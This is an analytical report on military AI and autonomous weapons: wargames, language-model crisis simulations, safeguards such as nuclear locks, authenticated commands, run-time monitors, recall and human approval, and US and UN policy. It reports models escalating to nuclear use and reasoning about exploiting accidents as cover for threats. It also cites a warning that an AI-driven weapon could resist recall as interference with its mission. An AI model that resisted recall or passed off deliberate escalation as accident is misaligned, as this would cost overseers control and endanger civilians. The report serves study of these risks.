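*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, built to study the role of speed. In its future scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

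The game escalated until people died, although the designers had wondered whether machines might destroy one another without anybody caring much. "It was a different game after that," Wong said in RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). She also said that the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and couldn't manage. The study concluded that the machines' speed had led to escalation that the players had not intended.

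Players also changed their machines' autonomy settings to show resolve. A government might do this to convince its enemy that it would respond to any attack, because an automatic response doesn't depend on a person holding their nerve. But the same setting removes the person who might notice a false alarm. If both sides do this, they will have the least control over their weapons when the crisis is at its worst.

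This was a single exploratory game with imaginary machines that behaved as the designers and players assumed they would, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems would escalate. It is better evidence of how people might use such systems, since the players chose the settings themselves. A tabletop game about the Pacific, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, also featured uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense (2024), that game led to a call for the United States to write rules to keep its drones from colliding with China's and setting off a wider confrontation.

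A much larger experiment included an accident with an AI weapon. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. The teams played advisers to the US president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

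In the first round, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well the crew had been trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The result is still worrying, because advisers should consider both accuracy and crew skill before deciding how much freedom to give the weapon.

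In the second round, the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had advised. It had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia, and the teams knew that it had not worked as intended. China then either escalated or tried to keep things as they were, and the teams chose their next actions. Among teams that had acted aggressively in the first round, 94 per cent did so again. Among those that had tried to calm the crisis, the figure was 65 per cent.

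These teams played the side that owned the faulty weapon, so many experts chose aggressive actions even after their own side's accident. The accident may not have caused those choices, because there was no comparison group without a misfire. China's behaviour did have a significant effect. The percentages do not separate mild pressure from an attack.

The researchers had three OpenAI models play the same game by simulating whole teams. The models agreed with the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions. After trying to calm the crisis in the first round, the models acted aggressively in the second in 73 to 86 per cent of cases. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and telling the models that every adviser was a pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. The newest of the three models was GPT-4o, from 2024, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

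### Language models in simulated crises

Newer wargame experiments put language models in charge of simulated countries or ask them for advice. They test the models' decisions and recommendations, not weapons. They are relevant because armed forces already use such models for planning, and a leader may ask one what to do in the minutes after an unexplained shot.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), models ran invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and a few arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are several generations old.

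*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more relevant test, because it included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The simulation had a small probability of replacing a side's chosen action with a more forceful one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and only the side that had one knew it was an accident. Accidents caused two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident raised each to the maximum. Gemini chose the third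 move deliberately.

This suggests that an accident's effect depends on how far its owner has already escalated. An error that turns a diplomatic protest into a show of force leaves room to recover, but one during a nuclear campaign may not. However, the game's rules determine the size of the effect. Payne programmed accidents to make matters worse, whereas a real malfunction can also stop a weapon from firing.

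The models sometimes considered exploiting an accident instead of trying to undo the damage. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident had opened a "madman" window, because the other side might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A human leader could be tempted to do the same if an unauthorised strike frightened the enemy, because admitting the mistake would give up that advantage.

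No model made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions. Each model used battlefield nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. After one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other reduced its own level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

Some of this may come from how Payne built the game. In a reply on the website War on the Rocks, researchers suggest that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them, not because of their own disposition. The researchers let models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and did not give them specific goals. They ran only three cases, a few times each, and admit this can't settle which explanation is right.

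Jensen and colleagues' results support the idea that the set-up matters. They asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. With variations and repeats, this produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

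GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and looks far more dangerous in Payne's, partly because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. The highest rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found for any model was 1.9 per cent. At that rate per turn, a player would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. Payne observed a far higher figure. The rest of the gap probably comes from having an active opponent, a position to lose and, in many games, a deadline. A real crisis has all of these, but it also has allies, advisers and the option of doing nothing.

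The answers also changed when the researchers repeated a question. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The answers also varied with the country being advised. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States, though the researchers note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

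Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. All of these models are older than the best ones now available, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The instability of their answers matters more to anyone planning to use such advice, because it means that one reassuring test shows very little. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to the same questions, so it is unknown whether people would have been more consistent.

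### Reasons to expect less escalation

A government whose drone fires by mistake can immediately say it was an accident, stop its patrols and offer to pay for the damage. The other side often has good reasons to accept, because a war would do it far more harm than the loss of a drone. Even the destruction of Iran Air flight 655 did not lead to a full war between Iran and the United States.

A state that attacked on purpose might also call the attack an accident. The claim is more believable after one strange shot in a quiet week than after 100 shots at once during a crisis, so accidents caused by a fault shared across a fleet would be the hardest to convince others of. The state also has to make the claim quickly. In Payne's games, the rules gave a side no way to prove that an action was accidental. Real governments can telephone each other and share records, so the games were a harsher test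 than reality in this respect.

The loss of an uncrewed craft may also calm a crisis, because nobody has died. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. RAND's game fits this, since the mood changed when people were killed. But leaders can also be less careful when no crew is at risk. Altmann and Sauer argue that drones have already removed some of this hesitation, and RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better. A state that uses drones may therefore have more incidents but find each one easier to settle.

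Frightened human crews on patrol have also fired at things that were not attacking them, as the accidents with air defences show, and an enemy may respond to their mistake just as it would to a machine's. Whether replacing these crews with drones would make a crisis more dangerous depends partly on error rates that nobody has measured.

It also depends on what the owner orders the drones to do. A crew that believes a missile is coming must fire or risk dying. A machine has no need to protect itself, so supporters of autonomous weapons argue that it could hold its fire. An owner could order its patrol drones never to shoot first, or even to accept being hit without replying. In the example of the strait, a glint of sunlight would then cause at worst a false report. The owner would sometimes lose a drone to a real attack, which might be acceptable if the drones were cheap but much harder to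 accept if the owner had only a few expensive ones.

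## Safeguards against unauthorised use and how well they work

An owner can order its patrol drones never to shoot first, but the order is useful only if the drones can't break it and nobody without authority can change it. Engineers first worked on this problem for nuclear weapons, and several safeguards proposed for autonomous weapons are based on that work.

### Nuclear locks

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airbase in West Germany where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American soldier guarding the bombs what he would do if the German pilots ran to their aircraft and started to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. Agnew recalled the exchange years later (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear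 Weapons Safety*).

Sandia National Laboratories' film *Always/Never* takes its title from the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when national leaders call on them and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. These aims conflict because every extra condition for firing can also block a genuine order. If a weapon needs three separate devices to work before it can fire, and each works 99 per cent of the time, it will fail on about 3 per cent of genuine orders.

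In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for all nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, including those held by American units. A permissive action link is a lock that interrupts a weapon's arming circuits until someone enters a code. The soldiers who hold the weapon don't need to know the code in advance, so they can guard it without being able to use it.

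Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed what such a lock might achieve, from the easiest aim to the hardest. It might stop a single deranged soldier, meet the legal requirement for American control, stop American and allied units from acting without orders in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the existing locks would probably stop a lone soldier and would deter disobedient units. To make a seized weapon useless, engineers would have to design it to destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. At his request, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then responsible for building the weapons, estimated that the whole programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

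Many commanders resisted, because a locked weapon is useless if the code doesn't arrive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Wiesner thought headquarters could send the code wherever it could send the order to fire, and could release codes to officers in the field if necessary. Commanders eventually accepted the locks, partly because the locks let them keep control of weapons they dispersed in a crisis to make them harder to destroy.

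Installing a lock doesn't guarantee that people will use it properly. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that the code for unlocking America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code, but this is hard to reconcile with Blair's evidence. He cites a 1973 technical manual that shows the code panel set to zeros, and quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, on a 1977 programme to remove the code from the launch centres. The command wanted a stronger lock because it planned to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, which would weaken the existing human check.

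A lock also stops protecting a weapon once someone opens it. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards focus on the period before the president authorises nuclear use, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike.

No unauthorised person is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon, either before or after locks were introduced, so it is hard to tell from this record how much the locks helped.

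### Locks for smaller weapons

Portable anti-aircraft missiles are more closely comparable to drones. In the 1980s the United States supplied several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan resistance groups. It later offered at least $100,000 for each one but recovered only a few dozen, according to Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015). The report examines how engineers might fit such missiles with codes, timers or location limits.

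Unlocking the missile would be fairly easy for its operator. Building a lock that a captor can't remove or bypass is harder, and so is managing the codes, which someone has to issue, keep secret and replace when they expire. Because Stinger operators train to activate, track and fire within ten seconds, they would have to unlock the missile before an aircraft appeared. Anyone who took it while it was unlocked could fire it.

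Poland has sold portable missiles with such locks. TWZ's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* cites a Polish government statement that its Grom missiles need individual starting codes. Investigators traced parts found after a battle in eastern Ukraine, including a launch tube that appeared to have been fired, to a batch that Poland had sold to Georgia in 2007. Someone may have captured the missile and either bypassed the lock or obtained the code with it, but it is unclear where or when the missile was fired.

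Drones make the organisational problem much larger. Governments keep nuclear weapons under constant guard and hope never to use them, whereas an army may launch thousands of cheap drones from the front line and lose many of them. But because drones are cheap, an army that launches 2,000 can probably accept losing the use of 20 because a lock wrongly stays shut on 1 per cent of launches. It could therefore tolerate stricter locks than nuclear planners could, provided that a single lost code or jammed channel couldn't disable the whole fleet.

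A launch lock leaves another part of the problem unsolved, because an autonomous weapon selects its target after someone has unlocked it.

### Authenticated commands

Authentication lets a weapon check that an order came from someone with the right secret key. The sender's computer uses the key to calculate a short code from the order. The weapon repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the codes don't match. The order also includes a serial number or a time, so the weapon can reject a copy that an enemy recorded and sent again later.

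Authenticating commands blocks takeover through the command link, as long as the keys stay secret and the software that checks them has no exploitable flaw. The best evidence that it can work is DARPA's rebuilt helicopter, which professional testers failed to break into. But authentication doesn't prevent malfunctions or overreach, and false navigation signals can still divert the weapon because they don't pass through the command link. Authentication is also weak against insiders, who already have keys. Owners can require two people to approve an order, but this works only if both pay attention. Blair says missile crews slept on duty for years, breaking the rule that two people watch each other.

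If 1,000 drones share one cryptographic key, an enemy who extracts it from a single wreck may be able to command the rest. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss to one drone, but the army must then distribute 1,000 keys, and a mix-up could make a drone reject genuine orders, including an order to return.

A valid key also doesn't prove that the order still stands. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each AI agent's authority to an identified person through a digital legal document. Software would check the document whenever the agent acted, and the person could revoke the authority. This could help with lapsed orders, though a weapon out of contact would not receive the revocation. The proposal is at an early stage, and the paper lists a formal threat model and empirical validation among the remaining work.

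### Tamper resistance

Tamper resistance makes a captured weapon hard to open, copy or reuse. Small Arms Survey suggests encasing the electronics in hard resin, using parts that crumble if dismantled wrongly, and erasing critical software after improper access. Limiting wrong guesses also helps. With a six-digit code and five guesses, a captor has a 1 in 200,000 chance of unlocking a weapon. With 1,000 captured drones, the chance of unlocking at least one is about 0.5 per cent.

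These measures mainly protect against use after capture, although they can also slow down an insider trying to remove another safeguard. They fail if the captor throws away the protected computer and installs a new one, as soldiers in Ukraine do with fallen quadcopters. Designers can make this harder by building the lock into the electronics that set off the warhead, but the drone then costs more and is harder for the troops who use it to repair. There is little evidence from conventional weapons, and the empty Grom tube is too ambiguous to prove much.

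### Limits on area, time and ammunition

Limits on where and when a weapon can operate can contain malfunctions and overreach, and a thief can do less with a weapon that works only in one region. These limits give little protection against an insider who is authorised to set them.

American weapon designers have used such limits for decades. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. The risk to civilians was very low because they had no reason to be there.

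The United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt missile launchers on land. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for targets that matched those in its library. It did well in tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

If the target moves, the area a weapon must search grows with time. After half an hour, a ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large, and a missile that must search all of it is more likely to come across a civilian ship, such as a ferry.

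Area limits fail if an enemy spoofs the weapon's position. A time limit can work without navigation signals if the weapon has its own reliable clock. Neither limit protects friendly troops who have moved inside the boundary.

CNAS says that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades. This is too generous, because one of CNAS's own examples, Patriot, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. LOCAAS is better evidence that officials sometimes reject risky weapons than that limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate prevents wrong attacks.

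An ammunition limit caps the harm from an unauthorised attack but doesn't prevent one, whether the cause is a fault, an intruder, an insider or the system exceeding its authority. A drone carrying two missiles can fire only two. An owner could also load eight and require a new code after every second shot. The cap follows from arithmetic, so it needs little experimental support, but the total harm also depends on how many drones are in the air. A hundred drones with two missiles each can still fire 200. The drawback is that drones need extra flights or may run out of ammunition in a real battle.

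### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor that engineers leave in place after testing can block a shot that breaks a rule. It mainly protects against malfunctions and overreach, but it can also stop some intruders who have broken into the main computer and can't change the monitor. The British replay of Mythos 5's attack supports keeping the monitor separate from the main computer, because a written instruction reduced the attacks but didn't eliminate them.

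A good monitor should have its own sensors and be able to stop an attack but not start one. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes that an autonomous weapon keep generating and checking coded keys for a particular target until it completes or aborts the attack. An override would cancel the key, and the weapon would have to wait for a new one. But the same rules would let a weapon learn from observation that a target was hostile and then attack it, which would make monitoring much harder.

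Simple checks, such as a boundary or a limit on the number of shots, are easier to build than checks that require legal judgement. An "ethical governor" would check whether an attack complied with humanitarian law, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that several technical problems remain unsolved.

Monitors also block attacks that should go ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet proposes 10,000 attacks, of which ten are wrong. A monitor that catches nine of the ten but also blocks 1 per cent of the legitimate ones will stop about 100 legitimate attacks, or 11 for each mistake it prevents. This might be acceptable for a patrol with cheap drones, but not for a warship's missile defence, where a single blocked shot could result in the loss of the ship. Public evidence on how often monitors catch or miss wrong attacks by armed drones is very limited.

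### Recall and self-destruction

A recall order instructs a weapon to abandon its mission and return. It can limit the harm from a fault or from a system that exceeds its authority, and it is the most direct remedy when the owner changes its mind. A recall fails if the order can't reach the weapon, if the weapon is already in its final dive, or if an intruder has locked the owner out.

Colijn and Podar warn that a recall could also fail if a system built on an advanced AI model treated the order as interference with its mission and resisted it. Engineers can reduce this risk by connecting the stop command to a circuit that the AI can't control and that cuts power to the weapons.

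Self-destruction is meant to stop captors from using a weapon, and a timer can trigger it without a radio signal. *Humanitarian Algorithms* includes rules for a weapon to disarm itself if civilians capture it and to destroy itself if enemies do. But a crashed drone may be unable to distinguish civilians from enemies, and a child who picks it up could die in the explosion. Disarming the drone without blowing it up is safer for bystanders but leaves more of it for an enemy to study.

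Self-destruct devices also fail sometimes. If each works 98 per cent of the time, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 100 lost drones will survive. One intact drone could be enough for an enemy to copy the design or find a secret key, so self-destruction is better at limiting how many usable weapons an enemy collects than at protecting secrets that all the drones share.

### The radio link under jamming

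An owner needs a radio link to recall a weapon, but an enemy can jam the link or try to take it over. CNAS notes that a data link could have eased worries about LOCAAS, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

Suppose a navy is choosing between two versions of a drone that will patrol a strait for four hours with two missiles. The linked version sends pictures to an operator, who must approve each shot. If it loses contact for 30 seconds, it holds its fire and flies home. The sealed version can receive satellite-navigation signals but has no command link. Before launch, its crew loads a patrol area, a list of target types and a time to disarm and return. Because it doesn't rely on a link, jamming the command frequencies doesn't change what it does.

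| Event | Linked drone | Sealed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy jams the command frequencies | Holds fire and flies home, leaving a gap in the patrol | Continues and may attack |
| Ceasefire begins during the patrol | Returns when ordered, or has already stopped if jammed | May attack until its time runs out |
| Enemy steals the command keys | May obey the enemy | Can't receive the enemy's orders in flight |
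| Enemy sends false navigation signals | May stray, but the operator may notice from the video | May stray unnoticed |
| Software mistakes a ferry for a landing craft | Operator can refuse the shot if the picture is clear | Attacks the ferry |
| Insider wants to attack a forbidden target | Needs approval rights during the flight | Needs access before launch, and nobody can intervene afterwards |

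A drone that must stay in contact with its operator to attack is safer against most mistakes, but an enemy with a good jammer can stop it from attacking. Commanders will be tempted to let the drone keep attacking after it loses contact. That would be a poor compromise, because an enemy with the drone's cryptographic keys could command it, and an enemy with a jammer could prevent its owner from stopping it.

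The sealed drone's main weakness is that it keeps patrolling after its owner wants it to stop. If the navy keeps 30 of them in the air on four-hour patrols and staggers their launches, the drones will have an average of two hours left when a ceasefire begins, or about 60 drone-hours across the fleet. One-hour patrols would cut this to about 15 drone-hours, but the navy would need four times as many launches.

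A drone's command receiver could accept only orders to hold fire or return, never a new target. An intruder with the keys could then ground the drone but not aim it, although a jammer could still block a recall. A weapon's permission to operate could also expire unless the owner renews it. Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* describes weapons that would stop working after a set date unless they received a coded signal from a satellite.

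The length of each permission sets the patrol drone's balance between "always" and "never". With ten-minute permissions, the drone disarms within ten minutes of losing its link. If permissions last four hours, a jammed drone behaves much like the sealed one. A navy could use short permissions in a tense peace, when a wrong shot might start a war, and longer ones once fighting has begun. No published trial seems to compare these designs under the same jamming, so the case for each rests on reasoning and field evidence about jamming.

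### Human approval and supervision

Human approval can stop a shot caused by a malfunction or by a system exceeding its authority. It can also stop some takeovers, if the intruder doesn't control the operator's screen. It doesn't stop an insider who has the right to approve. How much it helps depends on how many seconds operators have to decide, how many weapons they oversee and how good their information is.

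Some weapons leave almost no time for a person to approve each attack. CNAS gives the example of an American bomb dispenser that releases 40 small anti-armour munitions, each of which picks its own vehicle within seconds. Approving every attack would require 40 operators. CNAS argues that requiring live supervision everywhere could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. Half of the unguided bombs that American forces dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. The argument is fair for munitions released over a group of tanks that a person has already selected, but much weaker for a drone that spends hours searching for targets.

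With slower weapons, the problem is that one operator may have too many to supervise. Suppose each drone asks for approval once every ten minutes on average and each decision takes 30 seconds. Twelve drones take up 60 per cent of an operator's time, and 20 take up all of it. Because requests arrive in clusters, they queue even before the operator is fully occupied. In a standard queueing model, the average wait is s × ρ/(1 − ρ), where s is the average decision time and ρ is the share of the operator's time taken up. The average wait is about 45 seconds with 12 drones and four and a half minutes, six times as long, with 18. An operator who falls behind may start approving requests without checking them properly.

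More time doesn't help an operator much if the software's label is their only information, as in the Tornado shootdown. With a second camera, the operator can check the label and reject it if it looks wrong.

Public controlled measurements of people supervising armed drones are hard to find, even for 2025 and 2026, and reports on individual incidents are more informative. The officer in charge of the Gettysburg's battle watch let almost five minutes pass without ordering a ceasefire, and OpenAI's staff let their agents' run continue after a warning. Someone could have intervened in both cases, so having a person in charge is weak evidence that a wrong action will be stopped in time.

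Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders make some of their judgements before the mission. They would study a weapon in simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones, and then write an "advance control directive" that set out what it was allowed to do. The idea comes from medicine, where patients record their wishes in case they later can't decide for themselves. This approach would give commanders time to think, but they might not foresee the situation the weapon meets. Devitt doesn't test the idea.

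Owners may also want to prove afterwards that a person approved an attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose personal keys for the operator and the commander, and a record of what the operator saw and did. A tamper-resistant device would store the time of the order and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the record. If anyone later changed even one bit of the record, it would no longer match the stored hash. A similar device on the weapon would log when the weapon fired, to show that the order came first.

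This could expose a hidden autonomous mode. Inspectors could hardly find such a mode by searching the software, since turning it on might take only a software switch. It could also help investigators identify an insider. But it wouldn't stop the attack, and it couldn't show that the operator had understood the picture. Gubrud and Altmann describe it as an initial sketch.

### Precautions across a fleet

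Running different software on different parts of a fleet limits the damage from a shared fault, but it multiplies the work. If one program needs 30,000 clean trials, four need 120,000, and each needs its own updates and trained maintainers. Four programs may also give an enemy more flaws to find, though each flaw would affect fewer drones. The extra work is easier to justify for thousands of armed drones than for a few supervised guns.

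A cheaper safeguard is staged deployment, in which an army updates ten of its 1,000 drones and watches them before updating more. If the new version has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each flight, the chance of revealing the problem is 63 per cent over 100 flights and 95 per cent over 300. A fault that appears only in fog will go unnoticed unless some of the early flights take place in fog. The delay can also leave the other drones vulnerable when the enemy keeps changing its jamming or already knows about a security flaw that the update fixes.

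Both measures work better if units report failures to one another. Stumborg and colleagues recommend recording a system's inputs, actions and results so that users can share lessons and improve later versions. On the Gettysburg, sailors hadn't properly reported equipment failures up the chain of command, although at least one of the faults existed across the fleet.

The US Air Force already records minor problems with its nuclear weapons. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 incidents from 2009 to 2013, ranging from mechanical failures to deliberate breaches of safety rules. The total doesn't show how close any of them came to disaster, and a unit that reports honestly will look worse than one that hides its mistakes. A detailed list would also help an enemy, so allies might share it in secret and publish only a summary.

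CNAS wants commanders to investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants. The proposal would be better if it also covered near misses and attacks on friendly forces. For example, the missile that narrowly missed the second Navy jet was fired because of the same mistake as the one that destroyed the first.

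## Rules, legal responsibility and compensation

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so armed forces mostly decide for themselves which of these safeguards to use. The closest older law is Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which covers naval mines and torpedoes. It forbids states from laying drifting contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes as soon as they miss. Under these rules the weapon must become harmless, whereas under most modern rules on autonomous weapons owners are only expected to minimise or consider a risk.

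### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to guard against failures that could lead to unintended engagements or to "loss of control of the ...". The phrase "loss of control" appeared at least eleven times, and eight of those passages did not mention unauthorised parties. Those eight could therefore also cover a drone that stopped obeying its operators without any intruder.

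The 2023 edition dropped the phrase. In the equivalent passages, the Department of Defense refers to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This is broader in one way, because an enemy with a jammer can interfere with a drone without gaining control of it. However, it doesn't cover a drone that stops obeying without outside interference. The directive still counts this as a failure, but the 2023 edition judges efforts to reduce failures by the number of unintended engagements. A drone that ignored a recall order and flew into another country without attacking anyone would hardly affect that measure.

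Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticised the removal of "loss of control" and called the new directive "an inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision seemed designed to make it easier to add such weapons to the arsenal. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department revised the directive because of advances in technology and changes in its own structure and in the security environment, and said the core of the policy was unchanged. These are reasons to revise a policy, but they don't explain why the department removed "loss of control".

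The critics are right that the wording was removed, but this probably matters less than it seems. Both editions require mechanisms against tampering, and the newer one adds several requirements for control. Weapons must stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and inputs, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The department must also be able to switch off AI systems that show unintended behaviour.

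The 2012 edition also prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting its own targets after losing its radio link. It could attack only targets that "an authorized human operator" had already selected. The 2023 edition omits this explicit rule, but the practical difference may be small. Under both editions, a drone designed to switch to choosing its own targets when jammed would normally need approval from senior officials.

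In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The 2012 edition did not allow the legal part of that review to be waived, but the 2023 edition omits this exception. Legal review is probably still required, because a separate paragraph requires the military departments to carry it out and the waiver clause does not mention that paragraph. Outsiders can't easily check how the process works for a given weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system.

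President Trump signed the order to update the directive on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the 90 days ran out on 3 September. Tan wrote in late July that the update was still pending, and by early December there was no public sign that the department had issued it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate limits on military AI. The White House wants the new edition to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". If the department follows that wording, the directive could deal with unauthorised use more directly than either earlier edition.

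A directive binds only the department, which can rewrite it. Congress could pass firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step towards them, but a panel's approval does not make a bill law.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

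Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban blinding lasers and biological weapons. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. A loitering munition that could not tell a military radar from an airport's might fail this last test in a city but pass it over open sea. The reviewers could then approve it with an operating limit that restricts its use to open sea.

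The main weakness of these reviews for unauthorised use is that they judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. The Red Cross's commentary on the protocol explains that states need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. A review could therefore approve a drone that works lawfully when its owner controls it, even if anyone with a stolen code can redirect it. Reviews do cover known malfunctions, since a weapon that often hits the wrong target does so in normal use.

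Software also changes after the review. The US directive requires a legal review of modifications, and a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what officials approved. Someone has to decide what counts as substantial, and if an army updates its drones weekly, each update may seem too small to need a review. After a year, the software could still differ greatly from the version the lawyers examined.

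### The 2019 principle

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups acquiring the weapons.

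This principle is the most direct international statement on takeover, but it is not binding, and states need only consider these matters to follow it. A government could discuss hacking at one meeting, decide encryption was too expensive, and still say it had followed the principle. The text does not mention a commander who already has valid codes, though physical security might cover some insiders. Under another principle, people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to machines.

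### The November 2026 review conference

In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. According to Jurist, a legal news service, instead of opening treaty negotiations, the conference gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

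States did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Russia replied that existing law governs the technology, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

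*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. The plan then won majority support, but by Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that delegates apparently struggled to define. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

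Løvold writes for a publication of Lex International and favours a treaty. Løvold's account of the closed session relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but it fits the adopted text. It suggests that Russia was the last state to hold out and that the United States had helped to weaken the draft earlier.

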